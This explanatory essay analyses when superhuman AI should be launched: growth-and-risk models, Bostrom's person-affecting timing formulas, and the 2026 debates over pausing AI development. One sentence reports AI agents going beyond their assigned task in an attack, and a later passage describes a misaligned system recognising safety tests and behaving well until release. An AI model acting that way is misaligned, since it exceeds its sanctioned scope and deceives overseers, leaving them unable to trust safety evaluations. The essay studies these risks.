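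Moving faster improves humanity's chance of long-term survival only if risk eventually falls fast enough that the total over all time is finite. Otherwise, a temporary speedup makes no difference to that chance.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason why the hazard might fall. In their example, consumption is *Ax*, where *A* is the level of technology and a lower *x* means giving up more for safety. The hazard is proportional to *A*^α*x*^β, so better technology makes the world more dangerous if *x* stays the same. But as long as β is larger than α, people can cut *x* fast enough to reduce the hazard and still get richer. For example, if α is 1, β is 2, technology improves 16-fold and people cut *x* to one-eighth, then consumption doubles (16 × 1/8) while the hazard falls to a quarter (16 × 1/64).

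Whether people would choose to spend more on safety as they get richer depends on how they value consumption. A richer person gets less out of an extra dollar and has more to lose by dying, so safety behaves like a luxury good. If the value of extra consumption falls steeply enough with wealth, a planner cuts existential risk fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving indefinitely. The planner also spends more on safety today when faster growth is coming, because the future it protects is better.

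*Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, lists some of his objections to the 2020 model. He argued that it ties risk to consumption even though new technology probably causes the worst dangers, and that real governments may not act like an ideal planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model withstands his criticism, and it does tie risk to technology. His doubt about governments is harder to answer, and they accept that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough.

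Their result also assumes that everything speeds up at once, which matters more for AI. They construct a case where technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on their own timetable. Modestly accelerating technology alone then cuts the chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero. Binder's model shows a milder form of the same problem. With *h* at 0.1%, doubling the speed of safety research shortens the best wait to 18 years and raises the chance of success from 96% to nearly 98%. Launching after 15 years with safety research at its old speed lowers that chance from 96% to 94%.

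Transition risk further weakens the case for acceleration. If developing each technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of acceleration on such risks ambiguous. In the abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against general stagnation, but AI in particular could still be moving too fast.

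A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, suspected that the argument fails if the peak of risk is very high, as it might be with AGI. Moving through the dangerous period faster still means less time near the peak, so a high peak alone doesn't invalidate the mathematics. But it makes preparing before the risk rises much more valuable. The commenter suggested spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the rate of growth, which would flatten the peak.

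### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Until 2026 this was mostly an argument among philosophers and economists. In September, the chief executive of Anthropic took it up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He did not call for a halt. His reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task in the attack on Hugging Face. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

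At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a two-year delay lowers the chance of surviving until superhuman AI arrives by about 0.2 percentage points. With a transition risk of 20%, the delay raises humanity's overall chance of survival if it brings that risk below about 19.8%. Safety progress of 10% a year would bring it to 16.4%, a reduction more than twenty times as large as needed. Even at a hazard rate of 1%, the risk would have to fall only to 18.4%. The case for a two-year delay is strong at almost any published hazard rate if the extra time goes into safety work that succeeds.

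Those rates mostly leave out the danger from AI systems already in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the monthly hazard of running a model from the hazard of training a more capable one. Spreading the same advances over more months leaves the training hazard unchanged but increases the total hazard from running models. A slower pace is therefore safer only if researchers use the time to make the models less dangerous.

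Gan's example uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. The developer could instead spend the first months entirely on safety and then follow its original development plan. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, starting a year late means the plan needs only an eighth of its computers instead of half, and much of the rest can go to more safety research. In the version Gan works through, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose all the services from the first two years, and 13% of the total value over five years.

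These results assume a value for the productivity of safety research, the equivalent of *g*, which Gan notes nobody has measured. One of the rules Gan studies would cap the danger at about 1% a month and delay each advance by no more than a year. Meeting both limits requires safety research to be at least 57% as productive as in the fitted example. If it is less productive, no way of dividing up the computers will meet both. A regulator would have to commit to the limits before knowing how productive safety research is.

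Amodei thinks current models have made safety research far more productive, because researchers can learn from them how to build AI well and what goes wrong. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he rejected the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. In the model's terms, *R* and *g* are partly matters of choice, but this doesn't show how fast the odds can improve.

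Anthropic also delayed its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January 2027. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks and says the company was moving more than a hundred employees to safety, security and related work, on top of dozens who had already moved. Smaller-scale research continued. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities.

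At an annual hazard rate of 0.1%, a six-week delay lowers humanity's chance of surviving until superhuman AI arrives by about one hundredth of a percentage point, so almost any safety gain would justify it. A six-week pause may also delay arrival by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research makes up some of the time. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported at the start of November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

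Others thought the proposals far too modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt to reach an international deal. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland thinks developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

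Much of this disagreement is about *g*, the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. Cutting transition risk from 20% to 1% takes 30 years at 10% a year. Doing it in two years would require removing about 78% of the remaining risk each year. Amodei's stated hope of greatly reducing the risk would require a lower rate, though he also wrote in November of making the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. The complaint is reasonable, since the case for a short delay rather than a long one depends on that claim.

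Governments were less receptive to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused one because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's proposal as a Cold War playbook. Both are threatened actors in the sense of Binder's model, and each has a reason to accept more risk than would be best for humanity. Amodei himself insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

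### When a pause buys safety

A pause is worth having only if transition risk is lower at the end of it. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways for a pause, or a campaign for one, to backfire, and several of them would leave the risk about where it was. Regulation might produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If campaigners warn of disaster and none follows, they may lose credibility. AI companies that feel under attack could unite against their critics and push their own safety researchers aside.

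During a pause, development could also move to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret programmes. An exemption for national security would shift it towards the military, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Suppose a careful developer could launch today at a transition risk of 20%, or pause for two years and launch at 16.4%, while a careless rival would launch at 30%. The pause raises the overall risk if the rival has more than about a one in four chance of launching first.

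If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers may be able to make a sudden leap when it ends, and the world will have had no practice with the systems in between. McAleese adds that cheap hardware would let more groups build superhuman AI, including some that couldn't afford a safety team. In the example above, a leap that made the transition a quarter more dangerous would raise the risk from 16.4% to 20.5%, cancelling the benefit of two years of safety work.

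Growing computing power therefore both helps and hinders a delay. It lets Gan's developer spend a year on safety and still follow its plan with a fraction of its machines. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that it shortens the time a rival would need to catch up, from 12 months at the start of an agreed pause to under 6 after two years. The paper puts the last workable date for a review at about month 19 of a proposed 36-month pause, or month 25 if both sides do matching safety research. An agreement that limits the growth of computing power as well as training would presumably last longer.

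Pauses can also raise the hazard rate. Bostrom worries that they could sharpen competition between states, lead to accusations of cheating, or cause a recession that makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources. They also prolong exposure to existing AI and to dangers that better AI might have helped with. And a pause might never end. Each new group of decision-makers could find its own reason for waiting, and an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become a tyranny. A ban that was never lifted would lose the benefits of superhuman AI as surely as extinction would, with the large difference that humanity would survive and later generations would have the chance to lift it.

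Bostrom says these possibilities are numerous and quite plausible, but he doesn't say how likely they are. Some can't happen together. For example, a pause that nobody obeys won't also become a permanent ban. He thinks even an unsuccessful campaign could do some good by raising funds for safety research or getting the world to prepare.

Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead late in development, when extra testing may achieve the most. This needs no new enforcement agency, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Its weakness is that it would be short. Bostrom puts the present lead at a few months, and if safety work cut the risk by 10% a year, six months would lower a 20% risk by only one percentage point. A much larger reduction would require the burst of rapid safety progress that he expects at that stage.

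A government moratorium could last longer but risks bureaucracy, military exemptions and indefinite extension. An international agreement could cover rivals, and it would avoid some of those problems if it had no military exemption and inspectors could verify compliance. But if the ban outlived its purpose, development could not continue anywhere. For two countries in a close race, Bostrom suggests a more limited pause in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors would check that the biggest computing centres are idle while researchers work on the most urgent safety problems.

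## Does the answer change if only people alive today count?

Yes. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people alive today, the main reason not to wait is that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime, so the best date for superhuman AI is much earlier. If only humanity's survival counts, the best wait is about 30 years when the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Under the same assumptions about risk, Bostrom's model of the interests of people alive today gives a best wait of about eight months. But the model assumes that people die more than three times as fast as they actually do, and with a realistic death rate the best wait is around ten years.

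### Ordinary death as the cost of delay

Someone who dies of cancer a year before superhuman AI arrives misses its benefits even if civilisation survives. On the impersonal view, which also counts future people, this barely affects the best arrival date, because vast numbers of later people can still benefit. If only people alive now count, those later benefits can't make up for what that person loses.

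Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of a world population of 8.2 billion. If a failed transition would kill everyone, each percentage point of transition risk means 82 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore loses about as many lives as three-quarters of a percentage point of transition risk, if a successful launch would have saved everyone who died that year. In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, reducing risk by one percentage point justified a delay of ten million years.

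### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model offers only two options: launch superhuman AI immediately or never launch it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he supposes, medicine will keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

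$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 97\%$$

The general version allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0 m_1}{q_1 m_0}$$

If success added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the break-even risk would be 67%.

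Bostrom uses this result to argue against comparing building superhuman AI to Russian roulette. A Russian roulette player risks a life that was in no danger, whereas everyone alive today will die anyway. He therefore prefers the comparison with risky heart surgery. But a break-even risk of 97% doesn't make it wise to accept a 90% risk today if waiting would lower the risk.

### The best time to launch

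The timing model adds the option of waiting. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for another

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

years. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Here *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. The transition risk today is *p*₀. The rate *r* measures safety progress: if work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). For 10% a year, *r* is 0.105.

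Setting the derivative of *E* to zero gives the best time to launch:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, people should launch at once. With *p*₀ at 20% and risk falling by 10% a year, the expression is about 1.07, which gives a wait of 0.67 years, or eight months. By then the risk has fallen only to 18.6%.

Bostrom works out the best wait for many combinations, of which these are a selection:

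| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for the top right-hand figure, but his formula gives 31, so this must be a slip.)

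The best wait is short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. Very slow progress can remove the reason to wait, as it can in Binder's model. In the 1% row, safety improves so slowly that the model favors launching immediately, even with a 50% chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom's formula is nearly the same as Binder's for humanity's survival. Binder's best moment to launch came when transition risk had fallen to *h*/(*h* + *g*), where *h* was the yearly chance of losing civilisation. Bostrom's comes when it has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). This replaces the hazard rate with the death rate, with a small correction for *m*₁ because people are also alive while they wait. The death rate of 2.5% is 25 times the 0.1% hazard rate that gave 30 years, so Binder's patient planner launches at a risk of about 1% and Bostrom's at nearly 19%.

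The 2.5% death rate is the weakest number in the model. It gives people an average of 40 more years, but it assumes the same risk of death every year. Most people die late in life, and only about 0.75% of people alive today will die in the coming year. Since the launch would rescue everyone still alive, the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, not on how long they would have lived without AI.

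With a death rate of 0.75% a year, the same formula gives a wait of 11 years, until the risk has fallen to 6%. Today's population will die faster as it ages, which shortens the wait a little, but even a death rate of 1% gives nearly nine years. The best date is still decades earlier on the person-affecting view than on the impersonal one, but the case for launching within months largely disappears in this example.

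### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom next supposes that people care less about years further in the future. Discounting at 3% a year lengthens the best wait in the standard example from eight months to 2.6 years. After discounting, 1,400 more years are worth only about 33 years of life today, while the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, down from 35 times, so risking the ordinary one for it looks less attractive. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%.

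Better lives have the opposite effect. If life after arrival is twice as good as life now, still with 3% discounting, the model says to launch at once in the standard example. The following figures, worked out from his formula, show the transition risk at which launching becomes best when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year:

| Quality of life after arrival | No discounting | 3% discounting |
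|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Twice as good | 18.9% | 24.7% |
| Ten times as good | 19.1% | 32.4% |

Without discounting, the quality of life after arrival hardly matters, because the extra years already far outweigh everything else. It matters a lot with discounting, which makes people more cautious in the first row and more willing to take risks in the other two, where impatience for the better life outweighs the lower value of distant years. Even if life after arrival were infinitely good, though, launching at once would be best only at a risk below about 34%, because people who value that life so highly also want to be sure of reaching it.

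People are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this caution by making the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from studies in health economics. Without discounting, 1,400 years would then be worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. Adding this to the version with discounting and doubled quality moves the best date from "at once" to 1.1 years, when the risk is 17.9%. Another curve he tries gives broadly similar dates, but can imply much more caution when the potential gain is very large.

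All these variants keep the 2.5% death rate. Correcting it would lengthen the waits here too, but by less in variants where much of the reason not to wait is impatience for a better life.

### Priority to the old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the model without discounting, a person with a 10% chance of dying each year would do best to accept any transition risk below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after superhuman AI arrives, so waiting barely reduces their life expectancy until they begin to age. People whose lives are miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

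Many moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a position philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor would all prefer one. He doesn't quantify the effect. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though they are younger, so their youth doesn't reverse the effect.

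Whether the old are worse off is debatable. They have already had more life, and some people think that anyone who reaches about seventy has had a full one. On that view, the young have the stronger claim and the best date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that extra years seem worthless at eighty mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superhuman AI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that the very old value the time they have left, but it is weaker evidence that they would risk the lives of their grandchildren's generation to get more.

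### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work may go fastest once developers can test the finished system, as Bostrom expects. In one version of his more elaborate model, the system is five years away and risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

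If the risk today is 20%, it will be 11.8% when the system is ready. The best plan is to pause for the 3.6 months of fastest progress, which lowers the risk to 8.2%. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50%, and four and a half years if it starts at 95%. These results assume discounting, a doubled quality of life and caution about gambles.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up development as well. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is now to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. The launch comes four years earlier than before, with about two percentage points more risk. At a starting risk of 95%, the best plan in this version no longer includes any acceleration.

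He sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then deploying it carefully. The advice to deploy carefully depends less on the death rate than his short pauses do. If only length of life matters and people die at the actual rate, the same schedule of safety progress favours a pause of five or six years after building the system.

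The first half depends on haste itself doing no harm. In the model, developers who rush to build the system start with the same 20% risk, get the same burst of safety progress and remain free to pause. In a real race, they could start with a higher risk, make less safety progress and be unable to pause. Bostrom thinks that the time until the system exists is hard to change by much, and that people are more likely to have a choice about pausing at the end.

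Ordinary death rates might also change near the end of development. Dangerous AI applications could raise them, which would favour a shorter pause, while effective treatments for ageing could lower them and favour a longer one. If such treatments cut the 2.5% death rate by 90%, the best wait in the standard example would grow from eight months to almost 24 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, since new medicines need long trials and more time to reach everyone.

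Another model replaces the fixed launch date with a rule that depends on the results of safety tests. The decision-maker starts by treating risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely. Developers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. If developers ran a test before doing any safety work, a pass would lower the average estimate of risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. Under the best rule, developers launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures.

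This assumes that a dangerous system fails tests as often as it would cause a catastrophe. But a misaligned system might recognise a test and behave well until its release. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom cites growing evidence that current AI systems are beginning to show the situational awareness needed to do this. If so, passing a test could be much weaker evidence of safety than it is in the model.

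Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls when superhuman AI arrives, and an attempt to delay it could backfire in the many ways he lists for pauses. The same caution applies to attempts to speed it up.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to keep running it. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner is an ordinary utilitarian rather than someone who counts only the living, but living people would enjoy the benefits Jones considers.

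A simple version shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate *a*, and each year of running it carries an extinction risk δ. When the planner switches it off, consumption stays where it is. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running AI for another year adds *a* years' worth of consumption to every later year, and risks losing δ × *v*. The planner should therefore stop when

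$$a = \delta v$$

As people get richer, *v* rises, for the same reason that safety behaves like a luxury good in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Suppose growth is 10% a year, the risk is 1% a year, and *v* starts at 6. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last (logarithmic utility), that takes 40 years, over which people become 55 times as rich and the chance of extinction is 33%. If doubling consumption instead cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, *v* reaches 10 after four and a half years, and the planner accepts a total risk of about 4%.

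Two planners can agree about the technology and its danger, yet one may want to run it nine times as long as the other. Someone who thinks rich people gain little from becoming richer should tolerate very little extinction risk for the sake of growth.

Jones found that the planner tolerates a much larger total risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, and the benefit and the risk are now both measured in lives. If everyone faced a constant death rate and AI did nothing but halve it, average remaining life would double, and a one-time risk of 50% would break even however rich people were. The person-affecting case for taking large risks therefore rests mostly on medicine rather than wealth.

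Houlden (2024) summarised Jones's paper for non-economists and extended it to include growth without AI, and safety progress from pausing or investment. Both additions should make a planner more willing to stop for a while. With growth continuing without AI, the planner gives up less by stopping, and with safety progress, the planner can resume at a lower risk.

### Leaving out future people

Bostrom's choice of moral view surprised readers who knew his earlier work on the far future. Haggstrom complains that the paper's stated limits let Bostrom publish a case for haste and then, if anyone objects, answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

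In reply to similar criticism from other readers, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it is worth analysing separately because it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories share influence. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. His critics answered that governments do plan for later generations, for example when they store nuclear waste. They added that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

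Bostrom estimated earlier that about 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, which is some 10¹⁸ years of life. The people alive today, at 1,400 years each, have a combined stake of about 10¹³ years. If we add the two stakes together, future people's stake is larger unless they count for less than about a hundred-thousandth as much as living people. A moral parliament could avoid this result by not adding the stakes, but then it would need another rule for settling the disagreement, and Bostrom's paper doesn't offer one.

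One reader considered a milder sacrifice, in which people alive today would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the standard example with Bostrom's death rate, that sacrifice extends the wait from eight months to nearly 11 years and lowers the transition risk from 18.6% to 6.4%. Waiting five years would reduce life expectancy by only about 2%. On the person-affecting view, living people therefore lose little by waiting several years past the best date.

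### What people want

Living people also care about things beyond the length and quality of their own lives, such as their children flourishing and the world continuing. Haggstrom argues that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Overruling them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism, which he finds unacceptable with stakes like these.

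Bostrom expects people's concern for others to roughly cancel out, because a grandparent may want to delay superhuman AI for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild may want to hurry it for the grandparent's. That is reasonable for concern about when particular relatives die, but it doesn't cover the wish for the world to continue after they die, which both may share. Bostrom told a critic that this wish belongs in a separate analysis.

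Supporters of counting only people alive today doubt that those people care very much whether humanity continues. They point to falling birth rates and to voters who put cheap fuel ahead of the climate. Critics reply that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. People may do little for future generations in their everyday choices and still regard the end of humanity as a terrible loss. The choice about superhuman AI could lead to that loss, so choices about fuel or family size are a poor guide to what people would accept.

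Many people may not want radical life extension either. Several readers remarked that most societies give it no priority and that some people find the idea repellent. For those people, the model weighs the risk against a benefit they would decline.

### Consent, and the deaths that delay allows

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses surgery for themselves, but a company that launched superhuman AI would choose for everyone. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban and may be too much to ask, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

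Someone who favors launching soon could answer that nobody asks the dying to consent to a delay. If a majority must approve the launch, perhaps a majority should also have to approve the wait. There is still good reason to put the heavier burden on the launch, because a failed launch would leave nobody alive to change course, as the survivors of a delay could. But someone with a year to live might not survive the delay.

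How much the deaths during a delay should count depends partly on who is responsible for them. One reader argued that a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who die without it, much as someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint harms the patient. Another replied that the disease kills them, and that nobody has a right to discoveries scientists have not yet made. On that view, slowing AI fails to help people, whereas launching a dangerous system harms them, more like running a factory that gives its neighbours cancer.

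Failing to save 62 million people a year would still be an enormous loss if the means of saving them existed. But many people think killing is worse than letting die. If causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, a year's delay is justified once it reduces transition risk by about 0.075 percentage points, instead of 0.75. If safety work cuts a 20% risk by 10% a year, the first year of delay removes two percentage points, well above both thresholds.

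### Who dies and who benefits

Bostrom notes in a footnote that his break-even risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. In the simplest model, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is exactly as good as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second launch monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because it leaves survivors who could have descendants. One critic therefore argued that the first launch must be monstrous too.

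Bostrom replied that he meant the 97% to show only where life expectancy stops rising, not what risk is acceptable. He added that actively killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance. These are fair distinctions between the plans, but they don't explain why a gamble that could leave nobody alive should seem much better than one that leaves 3% alive.

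The model also averages the benefits across people. If only a tenth of people got the life-extending treatment, the average remaining lifespan after a successful launch would be 176 years, and a risk of up to 77% would still break even. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain. Haste is in the interest of people alive today only if most of them would get the treatment soon.

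Some outcomes may also be worse than death. Several readers feared that whoever controlled superhuman AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after success would be good, the break-even risk for a now-or-never launch would fall from 97% to 49%.

### How much longer would people live?

Critics called the 1,400-year lifespan arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and meant as an illustration. Even an unlimited lifespan shortens the best wait in the standard example only from eight months to five, though one critic claimed that a lifespan of a million years would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in nearly every case.

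The answer changes far more if the benefit is smaller. If success gave people 20 extra years instead of 1,360, the best wait would be almost 11 years, even at the 2.5% death rate. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superhuman AI defeating ageing itself, not just curing some of the diseases that come with it, though it doesn't depend on people living extremely long lives.

The argument also depends on there being no other way to save the same people. Readers asked why Bostrom tested the effect of better medicine without estimating how likely it is to arrive in the next few decades. They also raised brain preservation, which Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for people who die during a delay. If everyone were preserved and half could be revived, the best wait in the standard example would rise from eight months to about seven years.

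Bostrom accepts that progress in either preservation or treatments for ageing would be a good way to lengthen the best wait before superhuman AI. He thinks there is at least some chance that existing preservation methods already work, but hardly anyone uses them, and he sees formidable social obstacles to changing that. It would be easier to persuade people to take treatments for ageing, though progress on these has been slow. Less-than-superhuman AI might speed it up, which he counts as a further reason to put any pause as late as possible.

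## Which work should come first when time may be short?

If the transition to superhuman AI carries a risk of around 10%, it is much more dangerous than a decade or two of waiting, and work on the transition will usually prevent more expected loss than work on dangers that could strike sooner. War and pandemics still deserve effort, partly because they could make the transition go worse. Even though time may be short, a project that takes years can be better than one that takes months, unless superhuman AI is quite likely to arrive early.

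### The nearest danger and the largest

Suppose the total risk from everything except AI before superhuman AI arrives is 1%, and the transition risk is 10%. Cutting each by a tenth removes 0.1 percentage points of non-AI risk and 1 percentage point of transition risk. A year of work on non-AI dangers therefore has to achieve about ten times the proportional cut to do as much good as a year of work on the transition.

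The exact figure is eleven, because surviving the wait helps only if the transition then succeeds. If *a* is the non-AI risk and *x* the transition risk, the figure is the ratio of their odds:

$$\frac{x/(1-x)}{a/(1-a)}$$

It depends heavily on how long the wait is and how dangerous each year of it is. The table keeps the transition risk at 10% and shows how many times larger the proportional cut in non-AI risk has to be:

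| Yearly risk from everything except AI | 10-year wait | 30-year wait | 100-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 111 | 37 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The ranking changes where the figure drops below 1. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, slightly above Ord's estimate for permanent ruin from non-AI causes, that takes about 105 years. At 0.5% a year, it takes 21. This happens sooner if other people's safety work lowers the transition risk in the meantime. If the transition risk starts at 10% and falls by 5% a year, and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, the two kinds of work rank equally when arrival is about 26 years away.

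Uncertainty about when AI will arrive also favours work on non-AI dangers, because most of the state risk comes from the cases where AI arrives late. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 100 should use a figure of 2 in the middle row, instead of the 11 that applies to arrival in 10 years alone.

These figures compare the sizes of the risks, but how much one more person can reduce a risk also depends on how many people already work on it. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Each doubling of resources then raises that chance by about the same amount, and the value of one more worker is inversely proportional to the number already working. If 1,000 people worked on the transition and 100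 on some other danger, the next person to join the smaller group would reduce its risk by about ten times as large a proportion, which would almost cancel an elevenfold disadvantage.

Dealing with the nearest danger first also has some merit. If superhuman AI is 30 years away, a lasting cut in the yearly risk of nuclear war made now lowers the risk for all 30 years, while the same cut made in year 20 lowers it for only 10. Safety research on the transition has the same direct effect whenever people finish it, as long as they finish before superhuman AI arrives. Someone able to do both might reasonably work on nuclear risk first, even though the transition is the bigger danger.

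### Disasters that make the transition worse

The comparison so far includes wars and pandemics only if they end civilisation. A disaster that civilisation survives could still do lasting harm by damaging what a safe transition depends on, such as institutions able to regulate AI companies and trust between governments. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, similarly argues that the survivors of a disaster that kills billions could end up with less democracy, less cooperation and less openness to new moral ideas.

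MacAskill guesses that non-AI catastrophes remove about 3% of the expected value of the future. He attributes half of that loss to extinction and half to survivors facing the same dangers again or taking a worse course. If he is right about the split, a comparison that counts only extinction misses half the benefit of preventing these catastrophes.

Samotsvety puts the chance of a third world war within a decade at 15%. If civilisation survived such a war, the transition risk in the earlier example might rise from 10% to 20%. On that assumption, the possibility of war adds 1.5 percentage points to the average transition risk, which is more than the 1% chance that civilisation fails during the wait. If the same work reduces both the chance of war and the other non-AI risks, it has to cut them by about five times the proportion that work on the transition cuts transition risk to do as much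 good, instead of eleven times.

The doubling of transition risk is an invented figure, and a war could conceivably reduce that risk instead. A war that destroyed chip factories would delay superhuman AI, and frightened survivors might cooperate better. But war also gives governments a reason to rush weapons into use and to distrust inspectors, which seems the more likely result while the rivals are still fighting or rearming. Nobody has evidence on the size of either effect.

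The dangers of war and of the transition may also share a cause. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord argues that if the United States came close to AI that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to strike first. If so, an agreement that slowed the race would reduce both dangers.

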